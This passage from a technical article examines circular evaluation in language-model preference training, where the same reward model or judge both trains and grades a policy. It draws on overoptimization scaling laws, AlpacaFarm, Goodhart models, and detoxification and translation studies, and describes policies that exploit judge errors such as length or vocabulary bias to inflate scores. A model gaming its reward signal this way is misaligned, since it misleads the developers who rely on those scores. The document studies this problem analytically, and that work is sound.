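The experiment also does not show that readers would prefer the reviews from DPO, because this part of the paper used no human ratings. A dull review that keeps repeating its praise could score very well with the classifier. The KL penalty makes such text less likely, because the reference policy would rarely write it, but it does not measure whether a review makes sense. The classifier's mistakes also count as the truth. If it scores sarcastic praise as positive, a policy that learns to be sarcastic has improved by definition. Even a classifier that never made such mistakes would not show whether people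 want film reviews to be positive.

Rafailov and colleagues called the classifier the ground truth only in the sentiment test. For summaries and dialogue, they used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges.

### Later uses of the same design

Researchers still used versions of this experiment in 2025 and 2026. In *PITA* (2025), which steers a model while it generates text, a smaller IMDb classifier both picked the preferred completions and graded the output on 5,000 test prompts. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same RoBERTa classifier as the DPO paper, but turned its scores into Bradley-Terry probabilities. The true probability that one completion beats another was therefore known, so the researchers could test methods of estimating it.

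Defining the true preference also lets researchers simulate groups of users with different preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulated a majority who cared only about brevity and a minority who weighted positive sentiment at 70% and brevity at 30%. The researchers could then vary the minority's share, for instance from 1% to 20%, and see how well each method served it. With real users, they would have had to find such a group and measure its preferences.

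*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) made the design less circular by training its policies with a different sentiment model, originally trained on Twitter posts, and keeping the DPO paper's classifier for evaluation. A policy that exploits a quirk of the first model will not necessarily score well on the second. But both are RoBERTa sentiment models, so they probably share some errors.

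Papers from 2026 use the film reviews mostly as a controlled first test. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, followed the DPO procedure to study which pairs are worth labelling when only 175 comparisons can be labelled. They call the classifier a "well-defined proxy reward", a more modest term than "ground truth". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, used a sentiment reward to test a method that leaves GPT-2-large's weights unchanged and adjusts its internal states with as few as 256 trained parameters.

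*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) is unusually clear about what its scores mean. Its method for correcting biased labels raised the average sentiment score from 92.6% to 95.6%. For tasks without a classifier, the paper used labels from Anthropic's Haiku model as the target, and it describes higher win rates under Haiku as support for alignment with "that preference source". The experiment supports this claim, which is about optimization.

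### Gold and proxy reward models

Developers train language models on a reward model that imitates people imperfectly, so the training signal differs from the true preference. An experiment that uses one classifier for both cannot study this difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reproduced it by using separate reward models for the two roles. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for the true preference, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

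The proxy score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

*R* is the average gold score, on a scale where the initial policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score, and β describes how strongly the gains diminish and eventually reverse. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

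For best-of-n, no one has to estimate the divergence, because it follows from *n*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives a peak at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values for illustration. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold score of 1:

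| Responses sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples. Someone who saw only the proxy score would keep sampling past 147 responses, using more compute to get worse answers.

The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, again for illustration, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gold score of 1.36. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried predicted later results less well. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, correctly predicting results for *n* up to 60,000 after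 they had chosen it based on results for *n* up to 1,000.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

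Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimized. So the better frontier in the DPO plot means that DPO does better on the stated objective, which includes the divergence, but not that it is less prone to overoptimization.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

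Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons in the training data and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

In a simple model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a bell curve, and the best of *n* draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. So however a developer uses the labels, the expected gain cannot be much more than that from picking the best of 2*M* responses. A similar argument limits the gain from a divergence of *K* to √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the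 two limits applies.

This gives a rule for how far to optimize. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log *M* by 2.3, which justifies increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3. Returns on labelling also diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the gain by only about a quarter.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. A curve in log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted only slightly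 better than the alternatives. The finding of steeply diminishing returns is secure, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human preferences. They chose among responses from an existing model or reweighted them, and they list both gaps as future work.

### Simulated annotators and a human check

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) treated the preferences of simulated annotators as the truth, then repeated much of the work with people. The simulator had 13 annotators, made by giving different prompts to several OpenAI language models. For training data, it also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Before this noise was added, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for an additional person.

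The main test was whether the simulator could identify the best training method. Dubois and colleagues trained models with several methods on simulated preferences and graded them with simulated annotators. They then trained models with the same methods on human preferences and had people grade those. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, or 0.94 across the six models that remained after excluding those, such as GPT-4, that they had graded but not trained. PPO ranked first in both, followed by best-of-n and then expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n outputs. Six models is a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that conclusions about methods can carry over from simulated preferences to human ones.

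Conclusions about a particular model did not carry over. This table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

| Model | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before preference training | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on simulated preferences | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt | not reported | 50% |
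| PPO on human preferences | not reported | 55% |

According to the simulated annotators, PPO on simulated preferences improved the model by 10 points, but people saw no improvement. The simulated scores correctly identified PPO as the most effective of these methods but wrongly indicated that this PPO model was better than its starting point.

Label noise partly explains the result, since human graders rated PPO higher when its training labels came from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues found that one label differed from the majority of three others at a rate of 0.35 for people and only 0.1 for this prompt. But with human labels and graders, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, and the noisy simulator reproduced this fall while the single GPT-4 prompt did not. The single prompt also made best-of-n with 1,024 samples look much better than PPO, contrary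 to the human results. A judge can therefore match people well on individual comparisons and still mislead researchers about how far it is safe to optimize.

### Is the simulated gap the same as the gap with people?

An obvious objection to gold reward models is that they are too similar to their proxies. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model, the proxies and the policy were all versions of GPT-3. They raise the problem themselves, noting that the results might not transfer if reward models are strongly correlated with one another. It helps to split the error that developers care about into two parts:

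$$\text{proxy}-\text{people}=(\text{proxy}-\text{gold})+(\text{gold}-\text{people})$$

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. If both overrate long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers, both scores will rise, and the plot will show an improvement that people might not see. A proxy may also imitate a related model more accurately than it imitates people. Both effects would make the simulated gap smaller than the gap between the proxy and people. The simulated gap could also be too large, because the gold model may have quirks that the proxy fails to learn and that people don't care about.

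An example from the paper shows that the gold model's scores can differ substantially from human judgement. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. With 100 samples, the proxy's top choice was a nonsensical answer about a tornado, which the gold model correctly scored low, at −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top choice was an equally mistaken answer about potholes, but the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge. This is only one question, and individual questions are much noisier than averages, but here the gold model's error made the proxy's wrong choice look better than the correct answer.

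Later evidence resolves part of the objection. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Meta's Llama and proxies from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and gold scores still followed a regular pattern. Such patterns therefore do not require a shared architecture, though the models may have been trained on much of the same text. The human results in *AlpacaFarm* are more informative because they show that overoptimization also happens when people provide both the labels and the grades. They also show that its extent depends on the annotators. It is reasonable to expect a peak with human preferences, but not to infer its position from a gold model's curve.

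The main defence of the design is that researchers would usually have no measurement without it. Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores for 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, just over a million in all. Dubois and colleagues paid about 30 cents per human comparison, so even one comparison per response would have cost more than $300,000, and a single comparison is weak evidence when people disagree so often. A gold model also keeps the preference fixed while researchers change one thing at a time, such as the size of the proxy or the number of labels. People can then check a few of the resulting models, which cost Dubois and colleagues $242 per model.

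## How does circularity inflate a score?

Using a judge to train or filter a policy increases the share of the policy's responses that the judge overrates. If the same judge then grades the policy, it overrates those responses again, which inflates the policy's score.

### Selecting on quality plus error

Suppose that a response has a true quality *Q* and that the judge's score *J* is this quality plus an error:

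$$J=Q+e$$

We measure *Q* and *e* relative to their averages over the reference policy's responses, so both have a mean of zero. We also assume for now that they are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_e, and independent, so the judge is as likely to overrate a bad response as a good one. The variance of the judge's scores is then σ_J² = σ_Q² + σ_e².

A high score can come from high quality, from a favourable error, or from some of each. On average the two contribute in proportion to their variances:

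$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid J=j]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_J^2}\,j$$

Gao and colleagues use this formula to describe the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If quality and error have equal variance, half of any high score is error.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the highest *J*. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for it:

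$$m=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The value grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The two gains are:

$$\text{gain in }J=m\,\sigma_J\qquad\qquad\text{gain in }Q=m\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_J}$$

The reported gain is therefore 1 + σ_e²/σ_Q² times the true gain for any *n*. Drawing more samples raises both gains and widens the gap between them.

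Take *n* = 16 and set both standard deviations to 1, so that σ_J is 1.41. The judge reports a gain of 2.50, and the true gain is 1.25. A second judge's report depends on how far its errors go along with those of the first. If its errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with the first judge's errors, it reports a gain of m(σ_Q² + ρσ_e²)/σ_J:

| Grader of the selected responses | Reported gain |
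|---|---|
| The judge that selected them | 2.50 |
| A second judge, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 1.87 |
| A second judge, with independent errors | 1.25 on average |

The judge with independent errors is no more accurate on individual responses than the other two, but it gets the average right because the selection did not favour its mistakes.

The problem is even harder to see in win rates. If the baseline is one more response from the reference policy, the judge that selected the best of 16 will prefer it to the baseline in 16 of 17 cases, or 94%, because each of the 17 responses is equally likely to have the highest score. This holds for any judge, even one that assigns random scores. The true win rate in the example is about 83%, and with the random judge it would be 50%.

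### The same ratio under KL-regularized training

Fine-tuning changes the policy's probabilities instead of picking among finished responses, but the result is similar. With *J* as the reward, the factor by which the best policy under the KL-regularized objective reweights each response splits into one part for quality and one for error:

$$e^{J/\beta}=e^{Q/\beta}\cdot e^{e/\beta}$$

In the last exponent, *e* is the judge's error. Multiplying a normal distribution with variance σ² by $e^{x/\beta}$ and rescaling it gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean higher by σ²/β. So quality rises by σ_Q²/β, error by σ_e²/β and the judge's score by σ_J²/β. The rise in true quality is again σ_Q²/σ_J² of the reported gain.

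In the example, a β of 0.8 gives a reported gain of 2.50 and a true gain of 1.25, the same as best-of-16. The KL divergence is σ_J²/(2β²), or 1.56, slightly below the 1.84 for best-of-16. Halving β doubles both gains and quadruples the divergence. The KL penalty thus controls how far the policy moves but does not direct it towards quality and away from error.

Real training only approximates this optimum, but some evidence suggests that the normal model is reasonable for moderate optimization. Aouad and colleagues derived their formula from independent normal draws, and it fitted peak gold scores almost equally well when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting above. Their fits do not test the weaker assumption, that a judge's errors are independent of quality.

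### When the ranking comes out wrong

Suppose a rival method has a true gain of 1.4 and never used the judge, perhaps because its developers trained it on human demonstrations. The judge's errors on the rival method's responses average out to zero, so its measured gain is also 1.4. The best-of-16 model has a true gain of only 1.25, but its measured gain is 2.50, so the judge ranks the worse method first. The second judge, with an error correlation of 0.5, also ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the best-of-16 model at 1.87. Any error correlation above about 0.12 would reverse the ranking.

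The two methods differ in exposure, meaning how much the judge's scores have shaped each one. Exposure also differs in every comparison between a trained policy and its own reference policy. In the normal model, the judge still correctly scores the trained policy higher than its reference, because true quality does rise, but it exaggerates the improvement.

With equal exposure, circularity mainly inflates absolute gains. If one team uses best-of-16 and another uses best-of-4, with the same judge and reference policy, the gains measured with that judge are 2.50 and 1.46, while the true gains are 1.25 and 0.73. Both measured gains are twice the true gains, but the teams are still ranked correctly.

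Equal exposure to the judge is not quite enough to make two models' scores comparable. If a second model's responses vary widely in length and the judge scores longer responses higher, σ_e could be 2 for this model instead of 1. With 16 samples, the gain in the judge's score would then be 3.95, but the true gain would be 0.79. The second model would have improved less than the first under the same procedure but received a much higher score.

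An experiment with search engines shows something similar in real data. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) define circularity as the leaking of the evaluation signal into the system under test, and treat a system that ranks results with the same evaluator that scores it as a special case. They took the 60 best entries from a 2024 competition for retrieval systems. Human assessors and an LLM judge called Umbrela had both marked documents for relevance. Either set of marks can be used to give each system a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the system ranks relevant documents nearer the top. The two sets of scores put 8% of system pairs in opposite orders.

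Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's marks. This improved the systems according to the human marks, but it made Umbrela a worse evaluator of them. Disagreement rose to 18% of pairs, and twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people. The rankings of the 20 best systems agreed least. All the systems had been re-sorted in the same way, so unequal exposure can't be the whole explanation. The re-sorting probably removed most of the differences that Umbrela could detect, leaving scores bunched near the maximum, where small errors decide the order.

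### Why new test prompts do not help

Using the same data to select something and then to measure it is a closely related mistake that neuroscientists call "double dipping". *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrates it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The researchers used all the data to pick out the small volumes of brain tissue whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

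When they used separate data for the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so the task finding was an artefact and the object finding was real but exaggerated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this type in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They do not think all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may often be small or affect a side result.

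They usually remedy this with fresh data, which works because much of the noise in a scan is different the next time. Most of a learned judge's error, however, recurs on new prompts. If a judge overrates long answers or a certain vocabulary, it does so on new prompts too, and a policy that has learned to write long answers will also write them there. In best-of-n, every user's prompt is new, yet the inflation in the example is still 1.25. The equivalent of a fresh scan is a different judge whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

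Part of an LLM judge's error varies randomly between calls, and scoring the selected responses again with a second call removes the inflation caused by that part. If randomness accounts for half of the error variance in the example, rescoring lowers the reported gain from 2.50 to 1.87, which is still well above the true gain.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, offer a recent case of validation on new prompts with an old judge. They used GPT-OSS-120B to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each question without seeing the source passage, and GPT-OSS-20B, which had both the passage and the rubric, marked them. The researchers kept 15% of the questions for the final test, and GPT-OSS-20B marked that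 too:

| Model | Share of available marks on new questions |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same documents | 41.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge's marks | 71.7% |

The last result is good evidence that the policy did not just memorize its training questions. It doesn't show whether the policy learned to answer well or to write answers that GPT-OSS-20B scores highly, because either skill would carry over to new questions. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out score does not rule out hacking specific to the judge, and that they have no human ratings or second judge to compare it with. They also chose the reported checkpoint by its held-out score.

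The 30-point lead over supervised fine-tuning and the finding that the trained 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-OSS-120B and beat several larger models both come from comparisons with unequal exposure. Some of the improvement is real. On four benchmarks with fixed answers, accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points in mathematics and by 8.7 and 8.1 points on two sets of graduate-level science questions, where the original model had done no better than guessing. Because these benchmarks test different skills, the gap between these gains and 45 points does not measure the inflation.

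Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new inputs and new evaluators solve different problems. New inputs can expose memorized cases but miss a shortcut that works on the judge for every input. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

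### Errors that depend on quality

In the normal model, true quality keeps rising with the judge's score however hard developers optimize, so an inflated score only exaggerates a real improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores eventually fell, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be false in their experiments.

A small exact model from Wahi shows how the fall can happen. There are only five possible outputs, and the probabilities and scores are invented:

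| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A is nearly right about the common outputs and badly overrates two rare ones. Judge B is nearly right about everything except the most common output, which is worthless. With so few outputs, one can calculate the effect of best-of-n exactly. For judge A:

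| Samples (*n*) | Average score from judge A | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight samples, selection mostly picks output c, and the judge's score is only slightly too high. With more samples, it picks d and e increasingly often. By 100 samples, the output is worse than with no selection, even though the judge's score has tripled.

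Judge A would pass an ordinary accuracy test, since it correctly ranks 94% of pairs of different outputs drawn from the reference policy. Judge B ranks only 21% correctly, so it would fail the same test. Detecting this matters because, with judge B, quality drops from the start, from 0.31 to 0.18 with just two samples.

Wahi also compares other kinds of optimization, representing prompt editing as a limited shift of probability in one direction. With judge A, the limit helps because it keeps the policy from concentrating on output e, and the policy ends with a true quality of 0.60. With judge B, it ends at 0.04. The limit protects against mistakes that are rare in the reference policy's output, but not against common ones, which the policy can exploit with a small shift.

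There is also a general bound on the damage. If the judge's error always lies within a range of width *M*, then optimization can increase the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$$

The bound is often too loose to be very useful. For judge A with eight samples, it allows an increase of about 0.75, but the actual increase is 0.10.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also inflate a score if extreme ones are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

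Suppose that a reward exceeds *t* in a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's responses. Another policy could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses and otherwise match the reference policy. Its average reward would be higher by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed with the same spread, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of 150. Nearly all responses are unchanged, so average quality barely changes. A team that measures average reward would still report a very large improvement. The win rate would barely move, because each comparison counts only once, however large the difference in reward.

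By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. One of their examples shows that light tails are not enough without independence. In it, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the average, and its error on the rest is normal with a variance of 4. The judge is unbiased at every level of quality, but responses that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those that score at least 3 average only 0.34, because most very high scores come from unremarkable responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, but their conclusion stands,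 because average quality would rise without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results are reassuring about Starling, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and rewards are only indirect evidence about errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that falling gold scores, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, come from errors that depend on quality, but they do not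 rule out heavy-tailed errors in those experiments. Judge A in Wahi's model shows that true quality can rise and then fall without heavy tails.

### Routes from the training signal to the reported score

In the normal model, inflation depends on how strongly training selected for the training judge's errors and on how many of those errors the evaluation judge shares. The routes to inflation are listed below from most to least direct.

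1. The same judge trains and evaluates. The error correlation is 1, and the full inflation reaches the reported score. The effect is most immediate when the judge picks the very outputs that it later grades.

2. The judges share labels. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons will both learn the raters' mistakes, and a reward model trained on the evaluation judge's own labels will learn that judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that when an LLM supplies the labels, the reward inherits its blind spots. If label mistakes make up half of each judge's error variance and the rest is unrelated, the correlation is 0.5, as in the second row of the first table.

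3. The judges share a base model, like the two RoBERTa sentiment classifiers mentioned earlier, one for training and the other for evaluation.

4. The judges belong to the same family, as GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B do. The policy can also be a relative of the evaluation judge. Dietz and colleagues list a judge's preference for text from its own model as a separate problem, and a policy trained on a relative's output may benefit in the same way, which researchers call preference leakage.

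5. The team repeatedly selects checkpoints. Here the judge supplies no training signal at all, but the team keeps whichever checkpoint it scores highest. Averages over many prompts differ much less between checkpoints than scores do between single responses, so the effect is usually small. Suppose that true quality and the judge's average error each vary between 16 checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge then reports a gain of 0.25 from choosing the best one, and the true gain is 0.125. Every other decision made after looking at the score, such as when to stop training or which settings to keep, adds a little more selection. Some of this inflation comes from the luck of a particular set of test prompts, and new prompts do remove that part.

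This order assumes similar amounts of optimization. Heavy optimization against a loosely related judge can inflate the score more than light optimization against the evaluation judge itself. With both standard deviations at 1, using the evaluation judge to pick the better of two responses inflates the gain by 0.40. Using a different judge, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the evaluation judge's errors, to pick the best of 100 inflates it by 0.89.

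## How large is the inflation where people have checked the results?

The formulas for inflation require the variance of a judge's errors, which nobody knows for a real judge, so researchers have to measure inflation by asking people to rate the same outputs. They have done this for summaries, toxic language and, above all, translations. In most of these cases, the judge's scores correctly showed that a system had improved, but they could be wrong about the size of the improvement or which system was best.

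### Summaries and an over-optimized reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts using almost 65,000 human comparisons. To find out how much they could optimize against a reward model before it became unreliable, they trained a series of policies against an early version, using different KL penalties. They then compared the reward model's predicted win rates over human-written summaries with the win rates from labelers' judgments.

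With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, the actual win rate fell below the predicted one, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The inflation for this reward model therefore ranged from small to very large, depending on the KL penalty.

Training on a reward model still improved summaries, as judged by people, in the paper's main results. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain came from length. The reward model was biased towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of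 the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their human win rates by about 5 points, to about 65% for the largest policy.

In a similar test, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of *n* summaries using ROUGE, a word-overlap measure like BLEU. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved, matching labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models but only about 50% between summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. ROUGE had played no part in training that policy, so circularity can't explain the drop. The reward models still matched labelers on 62% of comparisons between that policy's summaries.

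### Toxicity classifiers after detoxification

Toxicity is a narrower property than the quality of a summary, and researchers often measure it with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw trained it on labelled online comments to estimate the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how closely its scores match people's judgments after developers have used classifiers to make a model less toxic.

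They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on web text, and tried three methods alone and in combination:

- **Filtering the training data.** Perspective API scored the training documents, and the researchers trained new models only on those below a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** A second classifier, built on the language model BERT, scored up to four continuations of each prompt. The system returned the first one with a score below 0.01 or, if there was none, the one with the lowest score.
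- **Steering.** A small classifier read the model's internal state as it wrote and pushed it towards text with a lower predicted toxicity.

Perspective API then graded the results, so the first method was circular. For the output filter, Welbl and colleagues chose BERT specifically to avoid filtering and grading with the same classifier, although both had learned to detect toxicity in online comments. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and checked whether any scored above 0.5. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective API's scores and human ratings of single continuations:

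| Method | Harmless prompts with a flagged continuation | Toxic prompts with a flagged continuation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 86% | 0.49 |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 24% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 2% | 29% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 0% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and steering | 1% | 8% | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of 300 continuations per setting. High classifier scores were rare after detoxification, so they oversampled continuations with high scores and corrected for this when averaging. The average human rating of toxicity fell along with the average classifier score, and the settings ranked in largely the same order on both. The improvement was therefore real, even for the method that used the same classifier for filtering and grading.

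People and Perspective API agreed much less on the outputs that it still flagged. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the researchers applied stronger methods or combined them. After strong intervention, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. The evidence for the strongest combination is limited, because only three of its sampled continuations scored above 0.75.

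The false positives in this result make a detoxified model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of inflation. Even without circularity, a successful intervention would raise their share of flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of texts are toxic, 91% of its flags are correct. If a good intervention reduces toxic texts to 0.5%, only 31% of its flags are correct, though the classifier hasn't changed. Inflation would come from toxic text that the classifier scores low. If the methods had produced a lot of such text, the average human ratings would not have fallen so consistently.

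The correlations don't fit a simple account of circularity either. When only the output filter was used, the BERT classifier that did the filtering correlated with human judgments about as well as it had for the original model (0.62 compared with 0.59), while Perspective API's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.35. With both filters, both correlations were lower.

The false positives had a pattern involving the word "gay", which appeared in only 0.7% of the original model's continuations but 4.1% of its flagged ones. With the strictest training filter, the share among flagged continuations rose to 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Optimizing the score further at this point might mostly teach a model to avoid the word.

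The classifier's scores also showed a gap between dialects that did not appear in human ratings. Welbl and colleagues prompted the models with tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English. For the model trained with the strictest filter, Perspective API flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. The average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

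Neither the classifier nor the human toxicity ratings measured how much the filtering hurt language modeling. The most strictly filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Human ratings can therefore confirm a classifier's score without covering everything that training changed.

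### Selecting translations with a metric

Translation researchers have studied the problem in the most detail, partly because they have many metrics to compare. In their work on metric interference, Pombal and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding to test direct interference. The system generates 20 candidate translations, scores each one with a metric, using the others as references, and returns the one with the highest average score. They compared this with greedy decoding, which generates one translation at temperature 0.

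The table shows results for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest. The last column, chrF, is another overlap measure, based on sequences of characters instead of words.

| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
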